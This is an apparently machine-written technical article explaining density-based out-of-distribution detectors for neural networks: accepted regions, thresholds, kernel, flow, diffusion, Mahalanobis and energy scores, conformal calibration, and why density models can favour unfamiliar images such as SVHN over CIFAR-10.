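# Density-based out-of-distribution detection and the set of inputs a network accepts as normal

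## What does it mean for a system to accept an input as normal?

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising inputs to a machine-learning model that differ from its training data. This is needed because a neural network returns an answer for any input it receives. A classifier trained to tell cats from dogs will label a photograph of an airplane as a cat or a dog, possibly with high confidence. To guard against this, a detector computes a score for each input, and the system acts on the network's answer only when the score reaches a fixed threshold. Otherwise, the system falls back on something else, such as a human operator or a simpler controller.

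Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, built such a system around a network that finds the runway in pictures taken during an aircraft's approach. One of their monitors computes four properties of each picture: brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the pixel values are) and the amount of edges. The researchers fitted a probability distribution to each property over the training images and cut off the extreme values at a quantile, for example 1%. A picture passes if all four of its values lie in the remaining intervals. The monitor doesn't check for a runway, so it accepts any array of pixels whose four values are in range, including a picture of a motorway or an image that no camera will ever record.

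### Score, threshold and accepted region

Write f for the guarded network, s(x) for the score of an input x, with higher meaning more normal, and t for the threshold. The accepted region is then

A = {x : s(x) ≥ t}.

For the runway monitor, s(x) could be the smallest of the four tail probabilities and t the chosen quantile. A is a set of possible inputs, so it is far larger than any dataset. There are about 10^1888 possible greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels, the format of the MNIST handwritten-digit collection, and a detector for such images places each one either inside or outside A.

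In the classic version of the method, the score is an estimate of density, or probability per unit of volume. If a fifth of the rods from a factory measure between 10.0 and 10.1 centimetres, the average density over that stretch is 0.2 / 0.1 = 2 per centimetre. An upper density level set contains all points whose density exceeds a given value; for the rods, it might be the stretch from 9.9 to 10.2 centimetres. Such sets are attractive because, among all regions that hold 95% of the probability, the level set of the true density has the least volume. Density is lower outside the set than inside it, so replacing part of the set with an outside region of equal probability would take more volume. A real detector has only an estimate of the density, so its accepted region is a level set of that estimate.

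Later work usually credits Bishop (1994), in *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation*, with the idea of guarding a network with a thresholded density estimate. Engineers in industry had difficulty showing that a trained network would keep producing reliable outputs in routine use, and inputs unlike the training data were an important potential source of error. Bishop proposed a quantitative measure of novelty, related it to the reliability of the network's outputs, and tried it on the monitoring of oil flow in multi-phase pipelines. Smyth (1993), in *Probabilistic Anomaly Detection in Dynamic Systems*, paired a model of the input density with a classifier for fault monitoring. Roberts and Tarassenko (1994), in *A Probabilistic Resource Allocating Network for Novelty Detection*, used a threshold on a mixture of Gaussians to detect epileptic seizures in a medical recording. *Support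 vector method for novelty detection* (2000) directly estimates a "simple" subset of input space such that a new point from the data distribution falls outside it with a probability chosen in advance.

### What setting the threshold fixes

Engineers usually set t from held-out data, examples from the training distribution that were not used to fit the score. Suppose they hold out 1,000 inputs and want to accept 95%. They sort the 1,000 scores and set t to the 51st lowest, so that 950 of the inputs pass. About 95% of future inputs from the same distribution will then pass, give or take somewhat more than a percentage point because of random variation in the held-out sample. The remaining share, about 5%, is the false alarm rate, the proportion of in-distribution inputs that the detector rejects.

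This procedure fixes the probability of A under the data, but not the volume of A or what else lies in it. A one-dimensional example shows this. Suppose the data follow a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and we calibrate three scores to accept 95% of the data. The first score is the true density. The second is −x, so smaller numbers count as more normal. The third is a faulty density estimate that gives 90% of its weight to the correct Gaussian and 10% to a narrower one with mean 10 and standard deviation 0.5.

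| Score | Accepted region | Probability under the data | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| True density | −1.96 to 1.96 | 95% | 3.92 |
| −x | everything up to 1.645 | 95% | infinite |
| Faulty density estimate | −1.96 to 1.96, and 9.54 to 10.46 | 95% | 4.83 |

These three detectors have indistinguishable acceptance rates on the held-out data. The third also accepts a separate region of inputs around 10, but the chance that a draw from the data lands there is less than one in 10^21, so no realistic held-out set will contain an input from that region.

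Even the first detector accepts inputs from a quite different distribution. Practically all points drawn from a Gaussian with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.1 lie between −1.96 and 1.96, so the detector accepts them. The terms "in-distribution" and "out-of-distribution" describe where an input came from, but a detector that receives one input at a time can use only that input's value, and 0.5 is an ordinary value under both distributions.

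Researchers test detectors on a sample of in-distribution inputs and a sample of out-of-distribution inputs. They measure the false alarm rate, which is the share of in-distribution inputs that the detector wrongly rejects, and the share of out-of-distribution inputs that it wrongly accepts. Both rates depend on the threshold t, but the most common summary, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), does not. The AUROC is the probability that a random in-distribution input scores higher than a random out-of-distribution one, so random scoring would give 0.5 on average. If three in-distribution inputs score 5, 4 and 2 and two out-of-distribution inputs score 3 and 1, the in-distribution input scores higher in five of the six pairs, and the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

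An AUROC does not describe a particular accepted region, because defining one requires a threshold. It also depends on the out-of-distribution inputs used to compute it. Xu-Darme, Girard-Satabin and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Pattern Identification*, point out that no dataset can represent every out-of-distribution image, so they use weaker tests with images from other datasets and normal images under increasingly strong perturbations.

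Many current detectors compute the score in feature space, the space of activations at a chosen layer of the network, often the last one before the output. A network might turn each image into 512 numbers at that layer, and the detector measures how usual those numbers are. The accepted region in input space is then the set of all images that the network maps to usual features. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. The network could tell cats from airplanes and trucks without learning anything that separates cats from dogs, so the features of the two animals overlapped heavily, and a standard feature-space detector reached an AUROC of only 0.537.

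### The claim about every accepted input

The safety claim one would like to make about a guarded network is that for every x in A, f(x) is acceptable. Computer scientists write such claims as a precondition and a postcondition:

- Precondition: s(x) ≥ t.
- Postcondition: F(x, f(x)) ≤ 0.

Here F is a function chosen so that it is at most zero exactly when the output is acceptable for that input. The notation comes from *Verification of Non-Linear Specifications for Neural Networks* (Qin, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2019), which uses a pendulum with friction as an example. A network predicts the pendulum's next state from its current one. The energy of a state is mgh + ½ml²ω², where m is the mass, g the gravitational acceleration, h the height, l the length and ω the angular velocity. Friction can only remove energy, so F is the energy of the predicted state minus the energy of the current one.

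There is a weaker claim that sounds much the same. It holds that f is right on most accepted samples:

P( F(x, f(x)) ≤ 0 | s(x) ≥ t ) ≥ 1 − ε,

where x comes from the data distribution and ε is a small tolerated failure rate. Ordinary testing can support this. If 3,000 independent accepted samples produce no failure, then with 95% confidence the failure rate among accepted inputs is below about 0.1%. But suppose that f gives an unacceptable output everywhere on the island between 9.54 and 10.46 in the example above. The probabilistic claim survives with an ε of around 10^−21, and the universal claim is false.

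The island matters only if some inputs in use come from outside the training distribution. Detectors are needed mainly because sensors break, surroundings change and people search for inputs that cause trouble. A guarantee that holds only under the training distribution covers none of these cases.

The universal claim could conceivably be proved, because f and s are explicit functions. The usual case is a ReLU network, whose units output max(0, z), where z is a weighted sum of the unit's inputs plus a constant. Two such units can compute the absolute value, |x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x), which is a straight line on either side of zero. Larger networks are also made up of flat pieces, but have very many of them. When both f and s have this form, a program can in principle check the claim piece by piece, though this may take too much computation to be practical.

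### Why verifiers want such a set

A proof about a network must apply to a stated set of inputs, and for most tasks nobody knows how to state the right one. Qin and colleagues would ideally have verified their properties for all "reasonable" inputs to a model, such as one that reads handwritten digits, but they found this set too difficult to define. They instead used a small ball around each test point x₀, containing every x whose coordinates each differ from those of x₀ by at most δ. They reasoned that test points are valid samples, so inputs very close to them should be reasonable too.

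The outcome of such a study is a percentage of test points. The pendulum's state consists of only three numbers, so Qin and colleagues could also check the energy property by brute force on a grid of 239,000 points. With δ = 0.02, the property held throughout the ball for 73.98% of test points, and their faster method of proof confirmed it for 70.00%. These guarantees cover only the neighbourhoods of points that the researchers already had. Shifting a handwritten digit two pixels to the side changes pixels at the edges of its strokes from black to white, which takes the image out of any small ball around the original, even though anyone would still call it a reasonable digit.

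One alternative is to describe the conditions of use. For the runway network, Dario and colleagues require, among other things, that the runway be fully visible, the daylight clear, and the aircraft inside a cone extending from 0.08 to 3 nautical miles out. Pilots and regulators can read such a list, but it mostly describes the world, and no formula picks out the arrays of pixels that show a fully visible runway in clear daylight. The cone condition can be checked, but only 7,868 of the 12,212 training images met it.

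A detector's accepted region, A, could serve as the missing definition. It has a formula, it extends to inputs that nobody has collected, and the system enforces it, since f never acts on an input outside A. The precondition therefore holds in operation without any assumption about the environment. But the inputs in A are not necessarily reasonable, as the motorway picture and the island around 10 both show.

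### Is distribution the right notion?

*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) argues that a monitor should predict whether the network will get an input wrong, rather than whether the input resembles the training data. It defines the scope of a model f as the set of inputs on which f gives the true answer, and a good monitor as one that rejects everything outside that scope.

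Guérin and colleagues argue, in part, that "out-of-distribution" has no clear boundary. They brightened test images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, in steps, and their network's accuracy fell from 93.7% on the originals to 80.4%, 55.2% and then 37.9%. The experimenter has to choose the step at which the images count as out-of-distribution. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) also treats the boundary as a choice, and asks researchers to define the relevant distribution for each application. For most tasks it recommends the distribution of labels, so that an input is out-of-distribution if it belongs to a class outside the training set. Guérin and colleagues agree that the term is clearer when defined by labels.

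Their other argument does not depend on the boundary. They simulated a perfect detector, one that rejects every out-of-distribution image and accepts every in-distribution one. Even when the out-of-distribution images came from new classes, which the network cannot classify correctly, the detector caught a median of less than 93% of the network's errors across 18 experiments. The errors it missed were on in-distribution images. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to choose thresholds, applies the same standard, judging monitors only by whether they reject wrong predictions and accept correct ones.

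Li and colleagues make nearly the opposite complaint. They keep the question about distributions and object that detectors built from a classifier's features or confidence do not answer it. Dario and colleagues instead reserve the term "out-of-distribution monitor" for monitors that use only the input, and class any that use the network's features or outputs as monitors of model scope. They separate the two because a strange feature vector may come from a strange input or from the network misrepresenting a normal one.

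The two standards disagree about some inputs. Valentin (2022), in *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications*, imagines two features that can each take the value A or B, and training data that contain every combination except B with B. If the model handles that combination well, a detector should not reject it under the model-scope standard, but one based on a density estimate may well do so.

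Guérin and colleagues' argument about grading monitors seems persuasive, since errors cause the harm and can be counted with labelled data. It also shows that "gives the correct label" is usually too strong a postcondition for the universal claim. Their network misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images, and the claim is false if even one of those 127 is accepted. A postcondition that excluded only the errors that matter would have a better chance of holding. In Qin and colleagues' example, a car's vision system may confuse a dog with a cat but must not confuse a tree with another car.

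Model scope is not a useful definition of A, though. If A were the set of inputs on which f is correct, f would be correct on all of A by definition, and computing A would require the true answer for every possible input. A region defined by density can be computed without those answers, so the claim that f behaves acceptably on all of it can be false.

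## How are density estimates turned into an accept-or-reject rule?

Most density-based detectors use log p̂(x), the logarithm of the estimated density, as the score. The density of an image is a product of thousands of factors and can be too large or too small for a computer to store. Taking the logarithm preserves the order of the inputs, so the detector accepts the same ones if the threshold is converted to match. Multiplying the density by a positive constant also preserves the order, so the detector can use a density known only up to such a constant.

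The methods model either the raw input, such as the pixel values of an image, or the features that a trained network computes from that input.

### Density of the raw input

A kernel density estimate places a small bump, the kernel K, on each of the N training examples and averages the bumps:

p̂(x) = (1/N) Σᵢ K(x − xᵢ; σ).

The kernel K is usually a Gaussian of width σ. To score an input, the detector computes its difference from every training example, evaluates the kernel at each difference and averages the results. Erdil, Chaitanya and colleagues (2020) explain in *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Kernel Density Estimation* that if σ is too large, the estimate spreads out and the density of real data drops, and that if σ is too small, the density is high at the training examples but close to zero at new examples from the same distribution.

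In high dimensions, no kernel width works well. Suppose an image has 784 pixels whose values are independent Gaussians with standard deviation 1. Two random images are then typically about 39.6 apart, and hardly any pair is closer than 35. At the typical distance, a kernel with σ = 1 has fallen to about 10^−340 of its peak, so a new image from the right distribution gets practically no density. Kernels with σ = 10 are wide enough to cover new images, but the estimated distribution is then about ten times as wide as the data in all 784 directions. Filling the gaps between training images with more data would take an impossible number of images.

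Erdil and colleagues avoid the problem by estimating many one-dimensional densities. They average the activations in each channel of a network, fit a kernel density estimate to each channel's average, and combine the results with weights from a logistic regression. This makes the estimation easy, but the combined score is not a joint density. Like the runway monitor's four intervals, it can accept an input whose channel values are each ordinary but never occur together.

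Neural networks can model joint densities of thousands of pixels. An autoregressive model puts the pixels in a fixed order and predicts each one from those before it:

log p(x) = Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁).

The detector runs the network on the image, looks up the probability of each pixel's actual value, and adds the logarithms to get the image's log-probability. If the first pixel of a two-pixel image has probability 0.5, and the second has probability 0.2 given the first, the image has probability 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1.

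A normalizing flow is an invertible network g that maps an input x to a point z = g(x), trained so that the training data come out looking like a simple distribution, usually a standard Gaussian. The change-of-variables formula gives the density of x:

log p(x) = log p_Z(g(x)) + log |det J(x)|.

Here p_Z is the simple density and J(x) is the matrix of derivatives of g at x. Its determinant measures how much g stretches volume around x, and the formula includes it because density is probability per unit of volume. Take the one-dimensional flow g(x) = 2(x − 3). The input 3 maps to 0, where the standard Gaussian has density 0.399. The flow doubles lengths, so probability that occupies one unit of x occupies two units of z, and the density at x = 3 is 2 × 0.399 = 0.798. Designers of flows use layers whose determinants are easy to compute, and the log determinants of successive layers add up.

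*Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) lists PixelCNN++, an autoregressive model, and Glow, a flow, as models whose log density serves directly as the score. Both can give unfamiliar images a higher density than familiar ones. The accepted region of either model is a level set with no closed form. A flow whose Jacobian determinant is the same everywhere is an exception, because its accepted region is the preimage of a ball around 0. Some researchers design flows this way so that a verifier can use them.

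A variational autoencoder assumes that each input was generated from a hidden code z, which comes from a simple distribution p(z). The exact density is an average over all codes and takes too long to compute. The model therefore has an encoder, which proposes a distribution q(z|x) of codes that could have produced x, and a decoder, which gives p(x|z). Together they yield a lower bound:

log p(x) ≥ E[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)),

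where the average E runs over codes from q(z|x). The first term is high when the decoder can rebuild x from the proposed codes. The KL divergence measures how far those codes depart from p(z). Detectors threshold either the whole bound or just the reconstruction error, the distance between x and its rebuilt version.

Because the lower bound never exceeds the model's log density, a detector that accepts inputs when the exact bound is at least t accepts only inputs whose log density is also at least t. It may reject some inputs that meet this density threshold, because the gap between the bound and the log density varies from input to input. In practice, programs estimate the bound from a few sampled codes, so the estimate can be too high or too low.

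Diffusion models learn from images to which the developers have added Gaussian noise. A network D, the denoiser, learns to recover the original. The usual score is the denoising error,

error(x) = E ‖D(αx + βε) − x‖²,

where ε is random noise and α and β set the mixture of image and noise. The detector adds noise to the test image, denoises it, measures the squared difference from the original, and averages over several draws and noise levels. It accepts images with a low error. The denoiser does contain information about density, since an ideal one moves a noisy image in the direction in which the log density of noisy images rises fastest. But the error itself is not a density.

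Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic (2026), in *DUO*, prove that this score can rank out-of-distribution inputs as more normal than in-distribution ones, even with an ideal denoiser. They split the difference in average error between the two kinds of input into two parts. The first is the difference that would remain if each kind had its own ideal denoiser. The second is the extra error from using the in-distribution denoiser on out-of-distribution inputs, which can't be negative. If the out-of-distribution inputs are easy enough to denoise, their total error is still lower despite this extra error.

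A one-dimensional example shows how this happens. Let the in-distribution inputs follow a standard Gaussian, and add standard Gaussian noise. The ideal denoiser halves the noisy value, so its expected squared error at x is (x² + 1)/4, which averages 0.5 over the in-distribution inputs. For inputs with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.1, the average is only 0.315, so these inputs look more normal than the in-distribution ones. A denoiser made for them would have an error of about 0.01, which is 0.49 lower than the in-distribution error. Using the in-distribution denoiser instead adds only 0.305, so their error stays below 0.5.

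Newer diffusion detectors therefore add or substitute other measurements. Javid and colleagues combine the denoising error with a measure of how strongly a middle layer of the denoiser responds to small changes in the image. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with a Single Unconditional Diffusion Model* (2024) reports that diffusion likelihoods are insufficient for detection and instead scores the speed and curvature of the path along which the model turns an image into noise. These detectors use a density model, but the regions they accept are not level sets of the density.

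### Density of the features

Write φ(x) for the features of x. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, assumed that the features of each class c follow a Gaussian with its own mean μ_c, and that all classes share one covariance matrix V. The covariance matrix records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. The computation has four steps:

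1. Average the features of the training inputs in each class to get μ_c.
2. Subtract the class mean from every training feature vector, and compute V from the differences.
3. For a new input, compute the squared Mahalanobis distance to each class, d_c(x) = (φ(x) − μ_c)ᵀ V⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ_c).
4. Set s(x) to minus the smallest of these distances, and accept the input if s(x) ≥ t.

The log density of class c at φ(x) is −½ d_c(x) plus a constant that is the same for every class, so a threshold on s(x) is a threshold on the density under the closest class. Lee and colleagues justified the Gaussians by pointing out that Gaussian features with a shared covariance lead to class probabilities of the same form as those a standard classifier computes. The reverse doesn't follow, since a classifier can also work well on non-Gaussian features.

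Suppose a network has two features, and the fit gives a mean of (3, 2) for cats and (13, 2) for airplanes. The features have variances 4 and 2 and covariance 2. Inverting the covariance matrix gives a squared distance of 0.5a² − ab + b² for a point that lies a and b away from a class mean. If the Gaussian assumption holds, 95% of a class lies within a squared distance of 5.99, so we set t = −5.99.

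| Features of the input | Distance to cats (squared) | Distance to airplanes (squared) | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 4) | 2 | 52 | −2 | accept |
| (5, 0) | 10 | 20 | −10 | reject |

Both inputs are at a Euclidean distance of 2.83 from the cat mean. The detector treats them differently because the two features tend to rise and fall together in the training data. At (5, 4) both features are above the cat mean, while at (5, 0) one is above it and the other below. The accepted region is two ellipses of the same size and orientation, one around each class mean. With more features, it is a union of ellipsoids.

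Real features often violate the assumption. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, found that the feature vectors of an image classifier called SwinV2 varied in length far more, both within and between classes, than the fitted Gaussians would allow. Inputs with short feature vectors got high scores whether or not they were in-distribution. This helps explain why the method often accepts plain black or single-coloured images, which activate the network only weakly. Their remedy, also called Mahalanobis++, rescales every feature vector to length 1 before the four steps. Of 17 tests with simple synthetic images on SwinV2, the original method failed 10 and Mahalanobis++ failed none, where failing a test means accepting at least 10% of its images.

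The rescaling also gives a feature vector and all its positive multiples the same score, so the accepted region in the original feature space is a set of unbounded cones.

A variant called the relative Mahalanobis score has a less obvious unbounded acceptance region. It fits one more Gaussian to all the training features together and subtracts the distance to that Gaussian from the distance to the closest class. In the cat and airplane example, with equally many images of each, the point (103, 102) gets the same relative score as the cat mean, (3, 2). The overall Gaussian differs from the class Gaussians only because the class means are spread out, and along the diagonal both distances grow by the same amount, so the increases cancel. A network with 2,048 features and 1,000 classes has at least 1,049 independent directions in which this happens. The rule does not exclude features far out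 in these directions, though there may be no image that produces them.

*Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) drops the shared covariance. It fits a separate mean and covariance to the features of each class and uses the full density of the mixture,

q(z) = Σ_y q(z|y) q(y),

where z = φ(x) and q(y) is the share of class y in the training data. The accepted region is a bounded level set. It looks like separate ellipsoids when the classes are far apart, and has no simple formula where they overlap.

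The method also regularises the network during training to keep it from mapping different inputs to the same features. The network has residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, and spectral normalisation limits how much each layer can stretch its input. Together, these make the feature map approximately bi-Lipschitz, meaning that the distance between two feature vectors stays within fixed multiples of the distance between the inputs (*probly*, 2026).

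Müller and Hein note that nobody has yet made Gaussian mixtures work as an add-on for classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. One likely reason is that each class has only about 1,300 training images, too few to estimate an invertible covariance matrix for 2,048 features. Sharing one matrix across all the classes avoids this problem.

Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, make no assumption about the shape of the distribution. They rescale all feature vectors to length 1, store those from the training set, and give a new input the score −r_k, where r_k is the distance from its feature vector to the k-th nearest stored one. They used k = 50 for CIFAR-10 and k = 1,000 for ImageNet.

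This distance gives a density estimate. If k of the n stored points lie within r_k of z, the density near z is roughly k/n divided by the volume of the ball of radius r_k around z, so a small r_k means a high density. Sun and colleagues prove that their rule matches the best possible classifier under the estimated density, provided that out-of-distribution features are spread evenly over the regions where the training density is low. The features of real unfamiliar images may not be spread this way.

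For k = 1, the accepted region is a union of balls of equal radius, one around each stored vector, restricted to vectors of length 1. For larger k, it contains the vectors that lie in at least k of the balls. The region can follow any shape the training features take, but describing it exactly may require every stored vector. On ImageNet, though, storing a random 1% of the training set, with k reduced to match, gave nearly the same detection results as storing all of it.

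The energy score needs no fitting at all. A classifier produces a number f_y(x), called a logit, for each class y, and converts the logits into probabilities with the softmax function, p(y|x) = exp f_y(x) / Σⱼ exp fⱼ(x). Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, use the logarithm of the denominator as the score:

s(x) = log Σⱼ exp fⱼ(x).

An input's energy is minus the log of the sum of the exponentials of the network's logits. In an example from "Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection", a CIFAR-10 photograph and a picture of a house number had softmax confidences of 1.0 and 0.99, but negative energies of 11.19 and 7.11.

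The score can be read as a density if we assume that p(x) = Σⱼ exp fⱼ(x) / Z, the form used in *Boosting Out-of-distribution Detection with Typical Features* (2022). Z is the constant that makes the total probability 1. Nobody can compute it for a large network, but *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) points out that it is the same for every input, so it drops out when the detector compares scores with a threshold.

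Ordinary training gives little reason to believe the assumption. In *Density-driven Regularization for Out-of-distribution Detection*, Huang, Wang and colleagues argue that the training loss depends only on p(y|x) and does nothing to enforce a correct p(x). Logits of 5 and 1 give the same softmax probabilities, and so the same loss, as logits of 105 and 101, but the scores are about 5.02 and 105.02. Liu and colleagues argue that training lowers the energy of the training data, but the loss does not depend on which of these scores the network produces. Any tendency for familiar inputs to score higher must come from the network's architecture and the way it learns, so it has to be checked by experiment.

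Liu and colleagues also fine-tune the network on additional outlier images, so that the energy is low on training data and high on the outliers. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) proves that the ideal result is equivalent to a classifier that separates the training data from those outliers. Such a score measures how dense the training data are relative to the outliers, so it depends on which outliers the developers chose.

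The energy rule's geometry is nearly the reverse of the Mahalanobis rule's. The score lies between the largest logit and the largest logit plus log K, where K is the number of classes, so the detector accepts an input roughly when at least one logit is large. It rejects a convex region of logit space where all the logits are low and accepts everything outside that region, however extreme. The same is true in the space of last-layer features, because each logit is a weighted sum of those features plus a constant.

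### Results on current image benchmarks

Researchers compare many of these detectors on OpenOOD, a standard set of image tests. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) describes the protocol, in which each detector runs on the same trained classifiers. OpenOOD takes its out-of-distribution images from other datasets and sorts them into "near" images, which resemble the training data, and "far" images, such as pictures of textures.

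Müller and Hein tested feature and logit scores on 44 ImageNet classifiers and five OpenOOD datasets. They set each threshold to accept 95% of in-distribution images and measured the share of out-of-distribution images that the detector also accepted.

| Score | Out-of-distribution images accepted, average over 44 classifiers |
|---|---|
| Energy | 53.0% |
| Softmax confidence | 52.7% |
| Nearest neighbour | 48.9% |
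| Mahalanobis | 42.5% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 41.8% |
| Relative Mahalanobis with rescaled features | 38.9% |
| Mahalanobis++ | 34.9% |

The averages hide large differences between classifiers. Mahalanobis++ accepted 17.7% of the unfamiliar images with the best classifier and 52.5% with the worst.

Older comparisons rank the methods differently. Lee and colleagues reported in 2018 that their full method, which also adjusts the input slightly and combines several layers, detected 96.42% of house-number images with a CIFAR-10 classifier, against 54.51% for the basic score. In 2022, Sun and colleagues found that the Mahalanobis score accepted 87.43% of out-of-distribution images with an ImageNet classifier, while nearest neighbours accepted 54.68%. The newer comparison, in which Mahalanobis did better on average, used different test images and mostly newer networks.

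Harder test images bring all these scores down. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) collected 655 images that ImageNet's makers had mistakenly put in its validation set. Each shows something outside the 1,000 classes, such as a small fish, the Denison barb, labelled "electric ray". They tested 21 detectors on eight classifiers, again accepting 95% of normal images. The best combination, a relative Mahalanobis score on rescaled features, still accepted 64.4% of the mislabelled images. A Mahalanobis-family detector did best on six of the eight classifiers, but only by a small margin.

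Methods that model the raw input are usually tested separately from feature scores. Javid and colleagues report that DUO's average AUROC is about 6 percentage points above that of the strongest earlier detector on 12 pairs of datasets. Their setting allows no class labels, so we can't infer from this result how DUO would compare with Mahalanobis++ on OpenOOD. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories* (2025) does compare a diffusion-based detector with classifier-based ones. It reports that its detector beat every rival in seven comparisons and lost to at least one in each of the others, with the rivals' figures taken from an earlier paper. On this evidence, feature scores are the better-tested choice for ordinary photographs when a good classifier exists, and diffusion scores are a serious option when there are no labels or the images are specialised.

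A better density estimate does not necessarily make a better detector. Li and colleagues took the Gaussian model behind the Mahalanobis score and gradually replaced its fitted covariance with the identity matrix, which ignores how the features vary. As they did so, the model fit held-out in-distribution data steadily worse, but its AUROC on a set of unfamiliar ImageNet-like images steadily improved. They also scored images with a diffusion model's training loss, which approximates a lower bound on the log density, and found the same weakness as in flows. Benchmark results are therefore weak evidence about whether the accepted region is close to a level set of the true density.

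### Conformal thresholds

Conformal calibration chooses a threshold that guarantees a limit on false alarms, whatever the quality of the score. It requires n inputs that were not used to train the network or fit the score. To reject at most a fraction a of normal inputs, the method sorts the scores of these n inputs from lowest to highest and sets the threshold t to the kth score, where k is a(n + 1) rounded down.

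With 1,000 held-out inputs and a = 0.05, k is 50. If a new input comes from the same distribution as the held-out inputs, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,001 places in the combined ranking. The detector rejects it only if its score takes one of the lowest 50 places, which has probability 50/1,001, or 4.995%. The 51st lowest held-out score, the threshold in the earlier example, is slightly too high because it would raise this probability to 5.09%. Ties between scores can only lower these figures.

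The proof assumes nothing about the score except that it was fixed in advance. It does require the held-out inputs and the new one to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of arrival is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, but frames from a few videos generally are not, because neighbouring frames resemble each other and a new video may differ from all the old ones.

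Some common methods set the threshold without the required separate calibration data. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) describes a nearest-neighbour rule that sorts the k-th-neighbour distances within a reference dataset of n inputs and uses the distance in position n(1 − α) as the cut-off, where α is the intended false alarm rate. If the network was trained on the reference inputs, their features may lie closer together than those of new inputs, so the detector could raise more false alarms than intended.

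The 5% limit holds on average over possible calibration sets and new inputs. A developer has only one calibration set, and if it contains 1,000 inputs, the actual false alarm rate will usually be between about 3.7% and 6.4%. A developer who wants 95% confidence that the rate is at most 5% can set the threshold lower, at roughly the 39th lowest score.

The guaranteed false-alarm rate is also an average over all normal inputs, so some classes can have many more false alarms than others. Müller and Hein set the Mahalanobis threshold to accept 95% of ImageNet test images and found that the rejected images came from only 634 of the 1,000 classes. If every image had the same 5% chance of rejection, about nine in ten classes would have had at least one image rejected. Calibrating a separate threshold for each known group of inputs gives the guarantee for each group, but needs enough held-out data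 from every group.

Conformal calibration doesn't limit how many out-of-distribution inputs the detector accepts, because its guarantee is proved only for normal inputs. All three detectors in the earlier Gaussian example could have the same guarantee.

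## Why do density models accept inputs unlike their training data?

In 2018, two research groups found that density models can rank images from an unrelated dataset above their own training images. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained Glow, a normalizing flow, on CIFAR-10, a dataset of animal and vehicle photographs. They then used it to score images from SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. Images in both datasets have 32 by 32 pixels and three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers in total.

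The researchers measured log density in bits per dimension, which is −log₂ p(x) divided by 3,072. Lower numbers therefore mean higher density.

| Images scored by the CIFAR-10 model | Average bits per dimension |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, training images | 3.386 |
| CIFAR-10, test images | 3.464 |
| SVHN, test images | 2.389 |
| Plain grey image | 0.589 |
| Random pixels | 15.773 |

The model assigns house numbers a log-density 1.075 bits per dimension higher than test photographs. That is about 3,300 bits per image, or a density about 10^994 times as high. The plain grey image scores higher still.

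Choi, Jang and Alemi (2018) found the same thing independently in *WAIC, but Why?*. Their Glow model had an AUROC of 0.075 on these two datasets, which means that for a random image from each, the house number had the higher density more than nine times out of ten. Nalisnick and colleagues also saw the effect in an autoregressive model and a variational autoencoder, and with other datasets. For example, models trained on FashionMNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, gave handwritten digits a higher density than clothing. The effect isn't symmetric, because Glow trained on house numbers correctly gave CIFAR-10 photographs a lower density.

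Averaging the likelihoods of five Glow models left the gap almost unchanged, and it was present throughout training. The researchers also trained a version of Glow whose volume term is the same for every image, and it still assigned higher likelihoods to house numbers (SVHN) than to CIFAR-10 images. For this version, an approximate calculation predicts the result from the pixel statistics alone. The two datasets have similar average pixel values, but house numbers vary less around them, so SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10, as the researchers put it. Moving an image's pixels towards mid-grey raised its density, as the calculation predicts.

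### Typical sets and the typicality test

Part of the explanation is that samples from a high-dimensional distribution can fall far from where its density is highest. In a standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions, the log density at distance r from the centre is a constant minus r²/2, so the density is highest at the centre. But the average of r² over samples is 3,072, so a typical sample lies about 55.4 from the centre. The log density at the centre is 1,536 nats (units of the natural logarithm) higher than at that distance, yet the chance that a sample lands within 50 of the centre is less than one in a trillion.

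The reason is volume. Going from distance 50 to distance 55 divides the density by about 10^114, but a thin shell at distance 55 has about 10^127 times the volume of an equally thin one at 50. The shell around 55.4 is the typical set of this Gaussian. In general, the typical set contains the points whose value of −log p(x) is close to its average, which is the entropy H of the distribution:

| −log p(x) − H | ≤ ε,

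where ε is a small tolerance.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, proposed that house numbers are like points near the centre of the Gaussian. They have high density under the CIFAR-10 model, but the model never generates images that look like them. A detector should therefore also reject inputs whose density is too high. The researchers' test works on a batch of inputs:

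1. Estimate H by averaging −log p(x) over the training images.
2. Draw many batches from held-out images, and record how far each batch's average of −log p(x) lies from H.
3. Choose a cut-off that 99% of these batches stay below.
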